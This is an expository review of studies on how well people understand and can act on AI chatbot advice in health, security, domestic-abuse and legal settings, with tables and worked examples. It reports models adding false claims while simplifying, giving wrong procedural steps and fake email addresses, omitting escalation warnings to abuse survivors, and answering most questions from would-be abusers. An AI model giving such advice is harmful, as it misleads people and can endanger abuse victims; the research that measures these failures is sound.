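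*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* suggests that people may overestimate how well they understand what they read. Participants read a long, medium or short consent form for a research study and then answered 14 questions about it. Although 95% felt well informed or very well informed, the average score was only 71%. Average scores were 79% for the medium form, 66% for the long form and 69% for the short one. The share who felt well informed was nearly the same in all three groups, so asking people whether they understood would have missed this difference. The short form's low score also suggests that a form can be made too short.

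### Testing what readers understood

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest way to test comprehension, because anyone can mark them and thousands of people can take the same test. But readers can guess, and the right option may remind them of something they would not have thought of on their own. If the advice stays on the screen, they can also search it for a matching phrase without understanding the advice as a whole.

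Free recall removes these prompts. The researcher takes the text away, asks what it said and counts how many of the important points the reader mentions. This is closer to what happens when someone closes a chat and walks to the pharmacy, though it tests memory as well as comprehension. Memory matters a great deal in practice. *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center of AI Health* (Ayre, Shao and Dunn, 2026) cites a review of emergency departments in which 47% of patients correctly recalled spoken discharge advice and 58% correctly recalled written advice.

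In teach-back, the reader explains the advice in their own words, as if to the person who gave it. A nurse might ask, "How will you take these tablets when you get home?" If the patient gets it wrong, the nurse explains again and asks again, so teach-back teaches patients as well as testing them. Researchers who want to know how clear the original advice was should score the patient's first attempt, since later ones also reflect the nurse's corrections.

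A chatbot could do the same by asking the bus driver what he will do first. It could then ask what he would do if the code went to his old phone number, which would show whether he could apply the advice or only repeat it. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* describes software that scores a patient's restatement by how close its meaning is to the original. Such software would have to be very precise, because "one tablet twice a day" and "two tablets once a day" are similar in wording but can have different medical consequences.

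*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) used restatement in an experiment with discharge letters, which tell a patient and their doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. GPT-4 rewrote three letters for patients, on high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. Doctors had listed 24 points in each letter that a patient needed to know for their safety. The readers were 48 people who work as practice patients for medical students. Each read the original and rewritten versions of one letter, in random order, and answered open questions in their own words with the letter still in front of them.

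Two doctors marked every point as fully stated, partly stated or missing, without being told which version the reader had seen:

| | Hospital's letter | GPT-4's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Missing | 34.8% | 24.3% |

The gain was largest for medication, where the share of points fully stated rose from 51% to 67%. The hospital's letter only listed drugs in a table, while GPT-4's letter explained what each was for. Advice on preventing complications improved less, and readers of GPT-4's letter still missed 37% of it. Many of these points require a reader to connect a symptom with an action, such as recognising that trembling may mean low blood sugar and then eating something. Even in a calm setting, with the text available, readers of GPT-4's letter fully stated fewer than half of the points. Most of those who gave their education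 had a university degree, so real patients would probably do worse.

A comprehension test can also detect an improvement that a readability formula misses. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026), 341 Italian adults received either an invented hospital letter or GPT-4's rewrite of it. The median comprehension score was 2 out of 5 for the original and 4 out of 5 for the rewrite. Yet on an Italian readability index where higher scores mean easier text, the rewrite scored slightly lower than the original, 48.6 compared with 49.9.

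Bert and colleagues assigned participants to a letter by whether their age was odd or even, rather than at random. This is unlikely to explain a gap of two points out of five. A bigger concern is that about a quarter of each group did not complete the comprehension questions. The study also used only one letter, so the result may depend heavily on how bad that letter was.

### Google's trial of simplified texts

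*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the largest comprehension trial. It tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts from six fields: biomedical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. Each participant read texts from one field and answered two multiple-choice questions about each text. The researchers wrote the questions before seeing the simplified versions, so they could not favour points that the simplification had made clear.

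To produce those versions, the team gave instructions and examples to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model. Two other Gemini models graded its rewrites of 123 practice texts. One gave each rewrite a readability score from 1 to 10. The other broke the original into separate claims, looked for each claim in the rewrite and listed any claim in the rewrite that had no source in the original. It then counted eight kinds of error:

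| What went wrong | Error points |
|---|---|
| A whole claim disappeared | 2 |
| A claim became less specific | 1 |
| A claim lost its nuance or connotation | 2 |
| The rewrite added something false | 4 |
| The rewrite added something off topic | 1 |
| A claim became false | 4 |
| A claim changed significantly | 3 |
| A claim changed slightly | 1 |

The researchers subtracted a tenth of the total from the readability score. Another Gemini model then revised the instructions to raise the result, and the cycle ran 824 times. These weights favour simplicity more than one might expect, because an added falsehood lowers the score by only 0.4 points. A rewrite with two added falsehoods could still score higher overall if it gained one point for readability.

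In one published example, Gemini's rewrite of a medical text improved readers' understanding but also changed a claim. The original text described a lung disease as an "increasingly recognized, progressive lung pathophysiology". Gemini's version was longer because it explained what emphysema and fibrosis are, and it said that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly". Correct answers to a question about what happens to the lungs rose by 38 percentage points, the largest gain in the trial. But Gemini also changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", which is a different claim because doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it.

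The trial had six arms. Participants saw the original text, the simplified text or both, and either could or could not look back at the text while answering.

With the text available, people who read the original answered 44.3% of questions correctly and people who read the simplified version answered 48.2% correctly, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was still about 4 points when participants could not look back at the text, although both groups scored up to about 9 points lower. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, people knew about 30% of the answers after reading the original and 35% after reading the simplified version.

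Most of the benefit came from biomedical texts, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 on finance, 3.8 on aerospace and computing and 3.5 on legal texts. Outside biomedical research, the average gain, weighted by number of participants, was only about 2 points, so accuracy in the remaining two fields, biology and literature, must have fallen slightly overall. Simplification also tended to help more with questions that few readers of the original had answered correctly, which makes sense because a text that people already understand leaves little to simplify. A chatbot's ordinary answer is usually easier to read than a research article, so simplifying it might help less than the biomedical figure suggests.

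Confidence rose more consistently than accuracy. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants' confidence in their answers rose by an average of 0.24 with the simplified texts, and their rating of how easy the task was rose by 0.33. Both increases were significant in most fields, including some where accuracy hardly changed. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. This matters for advice because people who are confident in a wrong answer have less reason to ask again, and readers of the simplified texts still got more than half the questions wrong.

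Several features of the trial limit what it can show about people seeking advice. It excluded anyone who did not use English as a primary language, and 93% of participants were native speakers. About 46% had a college or graduate degree, while at most 3% had not finished high school. Participants were also paid to read texts someone else had chosen. A person with a question of their own might read more carefully, or might be too frightened to take much in. Pilot studies asked for free-text answers, but many were too short to be useful, probably more because participants were taking a paid survey than because of a flaw in the method.

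### When simpler answers lose information

Simplifying advice can remove the facts that make it correct. *FactPICO* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote simpler summaries of medical trials than an older model, Alpaca, but added more false information. *Translating Legalese* (2023) describes a similar trade-off between precision and accessibility in summaries of US Supreme Court opinions.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict in answers to patients' questions using *REPQA*, a benchmark also known as RephQA. They collected 533 questions with reference answers from 27 public health sources and had nursing and public health professionals review them. They then asked 25 language models to answer at grade 6 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale and without medical jargon. They measured jargon as the percentage of words that appeared in a list of 2,058 medical terms. This measure catches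 short technical words that the grade formula misses, but it counts a term as jargon even if the next sentence explains it.

Most models missed the target, with 18 of the 25 writing below grade 6 on questions asking for advice, and some writing at grade 3. Without such instructions, chatbots tend to write at a higher grade level. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, four chatbots answered questions about a hormone disorder at roughly late secondary school or university level.

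The accuracy test used language models instead of human participants. One model wrote multiple-choice questions from the reference answers, and another tried to answer them using only the reply under test. The researchers revised questions that the second model could answer from its own knowledge. A high score therefore means that a reply contains the important information and that a language model can find it there, but it doesn't show that a patient could.

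Next, Qiu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward depended on how close an answer was to grade 6 and how little jargon it contained, with a penalty for trivial answers. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct. These are the results on advice questions for two of the models, with the version of the training that removed the most jargon:

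| Model | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for simple language | 5.2 | 2.7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 5.4 | 1.4% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, asked for simple language | 3.6 | 2.3% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after training | 5.3 | 0.9% | 75% |

Llama's accuracy fell eight points although its grade level barely changed. The main change was that it used half as many medical terms, and some information was probably lost with them. Qwen was more accurate than when the researchers had asked only for simple language, perhaps because it no longer wrote at a third-grade level. But with no instruction about reading level, Qwen had written at grade 7.9 and scored 86%, which was 16 points higher than when it was asked only for simple language.

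In one case, a user asked about cholesterol drugs. After training, the model named statins but merged the other classes, such as fibrates and niacin, into one general sentence. The multiple-choice test counts this as a loss regardless of who is reading. It is a loss for someone who cannot take statins and wants to know the alternatives, but the list might only distract someone whose doctor has just prescribed a statin.

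What a reader gains from simplification depends on how much survives as well as how much they take in:

points received = share of points that survive × share of those the reader takes in

In Holderried and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 dropped five of the 72 points in the hospital's original letters, keeping 93%. The main comparison excluded those five. In it, readers fully stated 38.5% of the points from the hospital's letters and 45.7% from GPT-4's versions. Counting the five as missed lowers GPT-4's figure to about 42.5% and cuts its lead from seven percentage points to four, assuming readers of the original letters would have stated those five as often as the others.

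This figure, like an averaged rubric score, can hide the loss of one vital point, such as a warning about a drug allergy. A better check would list the statements that every rewrite must keep, such as doses, warnings and deadlines, and reject any rewrite that omits any of them.

### Readers who ask their own questions

Few studies have tested comprehension after people questioned a chatbot themselves. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 Americans without medical training each read summaries of six medical research reviews. For three reviews, they read a plain-language summary by experts. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about each review, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary tailored to their questions. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven participants did better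 with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

Participants always read the experts' summaries first, so practice may explain some of the gain. They also spent longer on each personalised topic because they discussed it before reading the summary. The experiment can't separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of a better summary. Ratings were again a poor guide to understanding. Participants scored each summary on nine qualities, including simplicity and explanation, and none of these scores correlated with how much they had understood. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues, in which readers rated summaries by people and by language models about equally but understood the human ones better.

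Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that models added to summaries against excerpts from the medical literature. The excerpts supported 64% of GPT-5.2's explanations in ordinary summaries but only 51% in summaries personalised using a profile of the reader. Five short excerpts can't confirm every true statement, so the unsupported explanations were not necessarily wrong. The drop still suggests that tailoring an explanation to a reader makes a model more likely to make claims its source doesn't support.

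In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot to explain hospital notes to a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice test, and the chatbot's reward depended on the simulated patient's score. This is a more sensible target than a reading-grade formula because a chatbot can't earn the reward by leaving everything out.

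Jang and colleagues then tested the chatbot on people recruited from a university. Participants spent 15 minutes learning about a patient's note, which they could not see, by chatting with the chatbot, a medical expert or a non-expert. They then took a comprehension test. The researchers report that the chatbot taught people better than the non-experts did. But the note was about somebody else, and a student with 15 quiet minutes is in a very different situation from a patient who has just left hospital.

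Readers with low literacy are largely missing from this research. All of Chan and colleagues' participants correctly answered a question about numerical risk, and the researchers say the group may have been more health-literate than the general population. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), a language model reworded older adults' questions about technology so that others could understand them. Readers with lower digital literacy reported larger gains, but the median participant rated their own digital literacy at 4.88 out of 5, so few could have had much difficulty with technology.

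Bert and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Among Italians with no healthcare background, the median score was 1 out of 5 with the hospital's letter and 3.5 with GPT-4's. Among those with a healthcare background, it was 3 with the hospital's letter and 4 with GPT-4's. The gain was larger for people with no medical training, but lacking medical training is not the same as having low health literacy. Among those who read GPT-4's letter, people with sufficient health literacy understood more than people without it. The researchers recruited participants through social media and acknowledge that vulnerable people were probably under-represented.

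Some evaluators use simulated users instead. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, includes virtual patients with low health literacy. The researchers designed these patients to misread dosing intervals, nod along to hide confusion and respond much better to teach-back than to written instructions. Tests with them can show whether a chatbot detects confusion, but they can't provide evidence that teach-back helps people with low health literacy, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulation.

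## Whether the reader can carry out the advice

A person can understand advice and still be unable to follow it. The bus driver, for example, was stuck because the code went to his old phone number. To measure whether people can act on an answer, health researchers usually score the text with a checklist. Security researchers have also asked members of the public how hard the advice would be for them to follow.

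### The PEMAT checklist

The most common checklist is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A rater scores a leaflet or web page separately for understandability and actionability. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines a text as understandable if people with varying levels of health literacy can process and explain its key messages, and as actionable if they can identify what to do.

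The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability. Twelve of the understandability items cover the writing and layout, including everyday words, definitions of medical terms, clear numbers, a logical order, informative headings and a summary. The other five cover pictures and tables.

For each item, the rater enters 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree", and can mark some items "not applicable". AHRQ's instructions reserve "agree" for texts that meet the criterion at least 80% of the time. The formula is the same for both scores:

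score = items marked "agree" ÷ (items marked "agree" + items marked "disagree") × 100

A short text about a sprained ankle might read, "A sprained ankle is an injury to a ligament, a strong band that joins two bones. Ice and rest reduce the swelling. Most sprained ankles feel better within two weeks." Seven of the understandability items don't apply, because the text is very short and has no pictures or tables. It meets eight of the other ten, missing visual cues and a helpful picture, so it scores 80%.

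A second version gives instructions: "Sit down and rest your ankle on a pillow. Wrap some ice in a towel. Hold it against your ankle for up to 20 minutes. Do this every two to three hours." A rater might score the two texts for actionability like this:

| Actionability item | Explanation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least one action | 1 | 1 |
| Addresses the reader directly when describing actions | 0 | 1 |
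| Breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps | 0 | 1 |
| Provides a tool, such as a checklist, whenever it could help | 0 | 0 |
| Shows how to do any calculations | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Explains how to use any charts, tables or diagrams | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Uses visual aids whenever they could make it easier to act | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **1 of 5 = 20%** | **3 of 5 = 60%** |

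The explanation is clear, but a reader with a swollen ankle would have to work out what to do with the ice. The instructions solve that problem but still score only 60%. Many researchers treat 70% as a pass mark, although AHRQ's guidance doesn't set one. Adding a schedule with tick boxes would raise the score to 80%.

PEMAT covers only part of what makes advice actionable. The instructions would get the same score whether or not the reader had any ice. Instructions to hold the ice on for two hours would also get the same score, because raters must ignore what they already know about the subject. AHRQ warns that PEMAT doesn't assess accuracy and that a high score doesn't guarantee that a text will work. It recommends testing materials with patients.

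### What PEMAT scores show about chatbots

Researchers apply PEMAT to chatbots by scoring each reply as if it were a leaflet. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, three dental evaluators independently rated 132 replies, each as a complete text outside any conversation. A chatbot therefore gets no credit for being able to answer a follow-up question such as "What if I don't have any ice?" *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* cautions that PEMAT is not a validated measure of how well a chatbot counsels people.

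In several studies, replies were easy to understand but scored poorly for actionability. Answers about oesophageal cancer had median scores of 80% for understandability and 60% for actionability in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*. The gap was wider in *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, where all four chatbots scored 100% for understandability but averaged 20% to 45% for actionability.

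The oesophageal cancer study suggests that language models tend to give information rather than guidance on what to do. *Comparison of Japanese Mpox (Monkeypox) Health Education Materials and Texts* provides the best support for this. It used the same checklist to score texts from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary web pages. ChatGPT-4o's texts scored higher for understandability (77 compared with 67), but averaged only 5 for actionability, compared with 37 for the web pages. The web pages also did poorly, with only 3 of 119 reaching 70.

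Other low scores may have more to do with the questions than with the replies. *Large language models and child mortality* reports a median actionability score of zero across four models, but its questions were about the causes of death in young children. Someone who asks what causes a disease may want an explanation, and a reply without instructions can serve them well.

The scoring checklist also penalises plain text. In *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools*, two chatbots averaged under 4% on the understandability item about visual aids. A text-only reply that doesn't include a checklist can't score above 60% for actionability if a rater thinks a checklist and a picture would both help. Whether a chatbot passes can also depend on whether raters count a single item as applicable. In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education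 materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, three chatbots passed with 75% by meeting three of four applicable items. If the raters had counted a fifth item and the chatbots had failed it, the score would have been 60%.

Some newer studies report much higher actionability scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, which tested information sheets on childhood illnesses, ChatGPT-5.4 averaged 85% and Claude 4.6 averaged 74%. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek both had a median of 80%. Language models can clearly write text that scores well, although the topics, tasks and raters differ too much between studies to measure how much the models have improved.

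### Too much good security advice

PEMAT scores one text at a time, whereas people looking for security advice online have to choose among hundreds of recommendations. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) measured the quality of this advice in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*. They started with much the same web pages as Redmiles's 2018 readability study and had 1,264 documents left after removing off-topic pages. About half of these were advertisements, news reports or other pages with no usable advice. The other 614 contained 2,780 pieces of advice, which they reduced to 374 distinct behaviours, such as using unique passwords or covering a laptop's camera.

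The researchers measured three qualities:

| Quality | Who judged it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility of each document | Three members of the public | Filled in missing words from a list of options |
| Perceived actionability of each behaviour | Three members of the public | Rated their confidence that they could do it, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be |
| Perceived efficacy of each behaviour | Three of 41 security experts | Said whether it would improve a typical user's security, have no effect or do harm, and how highly they would prioritise it |

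On the missing-word test, a score of 50% indicates partial comprehension and 60% full comprehension. The average document scored just under 48%, although people rated it "somewhat easy" to read. People locked out of an account often have to rely on instructions from companies like Google, Apple and Facebook, whose pages averaged 45%, 42% and 38% respectively.

People were at least somewhat confident that they could carry out three-quarters of the 374 recommended behaviours. Only 49 got the worst possible median rating on any of the four actionability questions. For 89% of the behaviours, most of the experts who judged them thought they would improve security.

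Only 3% of the 2,780 pieces of advice were behaviours that most experts considered harmful or useless, so removing them would hardly shorten anyone's reading. But the experts placed 118 different behaviours among the top five they would recommend, and members of the public placed 146 among their top three. US government sites alone recommended 205 behaviours.

People have limited time and patience for security. Suppose five of the experts' 118 behaviours matter far more than the rest, and someone has time to adopt five. If they choose at random, they have only about a one-in-five chance of picking at least one of the five most important. Even if every recommendation is sound, they would probably spend their effort on less important behaviours.

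The figure of 118 probably overstates how much the experts disagreed. Each expert judged an average of 38 behaviours and might have ranked some lower after seeing the full list. But their estimates of risk suggest that they were too generous. The median estimate was that a useful behaviour would cut a user's risk by 37.5%. If the effects were independent, adopting ten such behaviours would remove 99% of the risk, which seems much too high.

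The experts were also sometimes out of date. All three who rated the advice to change passwords only if they are compromised called it harmful, although the US standards agency NIST gives the same advice. The high share of advice rated "effective" therefore reflects professional opinion in 2019, and nobody measured whether people who followed the advice suffered fewer attacks.

Dropping all the advice that people find hard would remove some of the most useful steps. In the study by Redmiles and colleagues, using unique passwords was the experts' top recommendation, but it was also one of the 49 behaviours with the worst possible actionability rating. Using a password manager, which makes unique passwords practical, was another. People need help with these steps more than they need easier but less useful ones.

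The actionability ratings were predictions by people who hadn't tried the advice, but they correlated somewhat with how many people reported following each piece of advice. The correlations were between 0.31 and 0.39, so each rating accounted for about 9% to 15% of the variation. Other influences, including which advice people thought most important, could explain much of the rest.

A chatbot could choose the most useful steps for one person, which a general web page can't do. HelpBench rewards shorter lists by deducting points for excess steps. But the bus driver would gain little from a four-step reply if none of the steps used his old computer.

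### Instructions that don't match the screen

A reader can't carry out even a well-chosen step if it mentions a button that doesn't exist. *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors like this in 900 GPT-4 responses to questions about passwords, scams, antivirus software and other security topics. Most of the questions came from FAQ pages. Over six months, five researchers compared the responses with official documentation and other trusted sources.

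They found that 73% of the responses were fully accurate, 68% thorough, 98% relevant and 83% direct, meaning that they began by answering the question. Only 415 of the 900, or 46%, met all four criteria. Responses to procedural questions, which ask how to do something, were the weakest:

| Type of question | Accurate | Thorough | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (437) | 76% | 72% | 84% |
| Conceptual (164) | 72% | 77% | 89% |
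| Procedural (299) | 69% | 57% | 78% |

The researchers then tested Llama and Gemini on 172 questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly. They found the same faults in all three models, though this doesn't show how often Llama and Gemini make mistakes overall. The most common content error was wrong or incomplete steps for using a program, with 169 cases. For example, Gemini's instructions for the Safari browser included opening a "Preferences" menu that no longer existed.

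One wrong step can make all the later ones useless. If each step in a ten-step procedure has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If the advice mentions a "Preferences" menu that is now called "Settings", someone used to computers may guess that they are the same, but a less experienced person might give up.

The models gave outdated password advice 65 times, recommending regular password changes and complicated mixtures of characters. Both take effort and bring little benefit. The experts in the web study had made a similar mistake, so the models could easily have learned it from human advice.

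The models recommended a product for the wrong purpose much less often, in 19 cases. GPT-4 and Gemini suggested a virtual private network (VPN) as protection against phishing. A VPN encrypts a user's internet traffic and hides their network address, but it doesn't stop them from typing a password into a fake page. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from marketing material, but couldn't check the training data.

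The most common fault was an indirect opening, with 260 cases. When asked how to set up the sign-in app Okta Verify, GPT-4 began with two sentences explaining what the app was. This wastes less of the reader's time than a wrong instruction, but it delays the step they need.

Prakash and colleagues advise people not to rely on chatbots for procedural questions, and suggest that developers make models refer users to official sources. This would help with changing menus and with contact details, since six of GPT-4's responses included email addresses and none of the addresses worked. But users may not understand the official pages. In the web study, the average Google, Apple or Facebook page did not reach even partial comprehension. A chatbot that looked up the current page and explained it might be both accurate and easier to understand.

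The study did not cover chatbots that search the web, and the models it tested are now old. The best newer models did well in Kim and colleagues' test, but nobody followed their instructions on a real device. Following them would be slow, but it would immediately reveal if a button was missing.

### When a correct step provokes an abuser

Advice can be easy to carry out and still be dangerous. This is a particular risk in technology-facilitated abuse, where a partner or former partner uses phones, online accounts or tracking devices to watch, harass or control someone. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models advise people in this situation.

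The researchers collected 193 questions from Reddit, Quora and published research, covering 17 types of abuse and 28 ways of committing it. In one question, a survivor describes the same problem the bus driver had: websites will reset her password only through a phone number she no longer has. Fifty-four of the questions seemed to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner, so the researchers analysed those separately.

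The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The researchers instructed GPT-4o and Claude to put the person's safety first. They rated 139 responses from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other models for accuracy, completeness and safety. They counted a response as unsafe if following it could endanger the person.

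Of the 268 responses, 86% fell short on at least one criterion. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The models recommended VPNs 21 times against spyware, account hijacking or harassment, none of which a VPN would stop. Five times they suggested jamming or faking GPS signals, although jamming is illegal in the United States.

Most of the safety problems were missing warnings. Suppose a woman finds spyware on her phone and asks a chatbot how to remove it. Resetting the phone is a reasonable technical answer and will usually work. But the man who installed the spyware may notice that the information has stopped arriving, realise she has found it and become violent. He may also delete evidence that she could have taken to the police. If the spyware shows him her screen, he can read the chatbot's advice before she acts on it.

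The researchers counted 80 cases in which a response did not warn that a change could lead to escalation. In 88 cases, the response did not advise the person to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and in 33 it did not warn about acting while being monitored by possible spyware or cameras. NYU's summary of the research suggests that a model should consider who controls the device. For the woman with spyware, that could determine whether she should reset the phone now, later or only with help from a support organisation.

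All four models also gave some help to would-be abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the would-be abusers' questions, even though their developers built them to protect victims.

The researchers thought only people who had experienced abuse could judge actionability, so they did not have the experts rate it. They used an online screening survey that did not mention abuse to find 141 people who described such experiences, and 114 of them completed the main study. Each rated five responses on how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow.

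Participants were at least somewhat confident in most ratings, from 72% for Ruth to more than 87% for Claude and Aimee. Aimee received the highest average confidence rating and the lowest average difficulty rating, but the experts had judged it the least safe. Advice may seem easier to follow when it leaves out warnings, so a developer who relied only on these ratings could make a chatbot more dangerous.

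Participants also did not give significantly better ratings to responses that the experts considered perfect. The experts rated only 22 responses as perfect, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The participants' comments were more informative than their scores. They mentioned technical difficulties 92 times, fear of escalation 72 times, money 43 times and logistical problems 26 times. When one response advised getting a separate phone plan, a participant pointed out that this would be hard "when my spouse is paying the bills" and could start an argument about why she wanted one. An expert who checked every fact about phone plans could still miss both problems.

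Participants also disagreed considerably about the same responses. Some disagreement is natural here because readers' circumstances differ, though in most rating studies it would suggest a poor measure. Getting a new phone plan is easy for someone with her own income and a separate home but may be impossible for someone without them, and an average rating hides this difference.

Participants also often complained about length. They described responses as overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth, which adds the same introduction to every reply. One of its replies was 692 words long. But the experts often marked responses down for leaving things out, such as the possibility that spyware could survive a reset. Adding everything the experts wanted would make replies even longer, and frightened people might not finish them.

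Prakash and colleagues suggest replacing general introductions with warnings that fit the question, but they haven't tested this. Putting the most urgent warning before the technical steps would probably help, as would leaving rarer complications until the person asks. Ordinary security advice has the same problem of priorities, but here the wrong order can get someone hurt.

The study may have underestimated Ruth and Aimee. Both chatbots sometimes began by asking questions, but the researchers wrote their prompts to skip these questions so that every model would answer in one turn. A chatbot that first asks whether the abuser lives in the same home might give safer advice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are also old models, but most of the newer models in HelpBench left out the same warning about spyware.

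### What a person without a lawyer needs

Legal problems add another difficulty because the correct steps depend on where a person lives and how much time they have left. Suppose a tenant in the United States receives court papers saying her landlord wants to evict her. A chatbot tells her that tenants have rights, she should respond promptly and she may wish to consult a lawyer. This is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't tell her enough to respond to the court.

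To do that, she needs the rules for her state, and sometimes for her city. She needs the exact deadline, since missing it could let the landlord win without a hearing. She also needs the right form, instructions for filing it, including what to do if she can't afford the fee, and the name of an organisation that handles eviction cases in her area and takes clients with her income. If any of these is missing or wrong, the rest may not help her.

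Margaret Hagan, who directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford University, has been developing standards for such answers. Hagan (2023), in *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help*, argues that whether AI can help people with problems such as housing, debt and domestic violence matters more for public policy than whether it can pass legal exams. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* groups the criteria into six categories:

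- the types of content in the answer
- the accuracy and quality of the content
- its presentation and format
- lack of bias
- whether people use the tool in an informed way
- the sources behind the tool, as an indirect sign of quality

Listing types of content separately from accuracy is useful because a test of accuracy alone would miss the main fault in the general reply to the tenant, which contains no false statements. A rubric could give separate points for the jurisdiction, deadline, form and source of help. It could also fail any answer that doesn't help the tenant find the deadline.

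Hagan's lab based its first criteria for judging legal answers on the views of legal-help experts, and has since interviewed users and more experts to expand and rank the criteria. Hagan's *Measuring What Matters* presents the resulting rubric as a standard method that the field had lacked. Users can add criteria that lawyers might overlook, such as whether a person can get to a courthouse during working hours.

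Finding the right organisation can take several questions. If someone writes "my landlord changed the locks", the best place to send them may depend on whether a judge has already ordered an eviction. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, studied FETCH, a program that sorts legal problems into categories so that it can refer people to suitable help. It combines several inexpensive language models and asks follow-up questions when it needs more information.

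Expert attorneys, with help from language models, evaluated the questions. Steenhuis and Harvey also worked with staff who interview new legal-aid clients to produce a rubric for the questions. The inexpensive models were good at choosing a category, but writing good questions in plain language seemed to require a more advanced and expensive model. A person who misunderstands a question may give an answer that sends them to the wrong office, so a legal-aid group that chose a model only by how well it sorted complete descriptions might save money but get worse referrals.

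### Whether general information is safer

Because specific steps can go wrong in these ways, a developer might decide to offer only general information. US courts often make a similar distinction, letting staff explain procedures but not advise people on what to do. Some evidence supports this caution. GPT-4 was less accurate on procedural questions than on factual ones, and a specific step can carry legal risks, as Gemini's advice about the builder did. A wrong deadline may also be worse than no deadline if it stops the tenant from looking up the right one.

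General information also has a drawback, because people have to work out the missing details themselves. Suppose 100 tenants receive eviction papers. If a chatbot tells them only to reply before the deadline, 40 find the date and reply in time. If it gives them a date, 80 reply by then. If that date is right for 90% of those 80, 72 reply in time and eight are late because they trusted the chatbot. With these invented numbers, giving a date is better for the group as long as it is right more than half the time.

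General information can be better than specific advice when a wrong step does serious damage. If the same numbers applied to people with spyware on their phones, and each wrong step did five times as much harm as a right one did good, specific advice would be worth 72 − 5 × 8 = 32, compared with 40 for general information. Specific advice would need to be right about 92% of the time to be the better choice.

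This comparison favors general information because it assumes that vague advice harms nobody. Even advice as general as "change your passwords" could alert an abuser who shares the account. People who receive only general information still have to act, and they may choose a worse step than the chatbot would have suggested.

A chatbot can often give specific advice without asking the person to trust its memory. It could ask the tenant which state she lives in, tell her to look for the deadline on the court papers, link to the court's own form, and suggest that she call the clerk's office to confirm the date. Each of these is a definite step, and she would be much less likely to lose the case because of a mistake by the chatbot.

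## How information is lost between user and model in health advice

A chatbot will have the name of the tenant's state only if she mentions it or is asked for it. People with a health problem may also leave out important details, because they often don't know which symptoms matter. Studies that start from a finished text can't measure what people leave out when they describe a problem, or which of a chatbot's suggestions they accept. A randomised trial from the University of Oxford measured both.

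### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical cases, called vignettes, to treat as their own situation. In one vignette, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

For each vignette, participants chose a disposition, meaning the level of care they needed, from five options: looking after themselves at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

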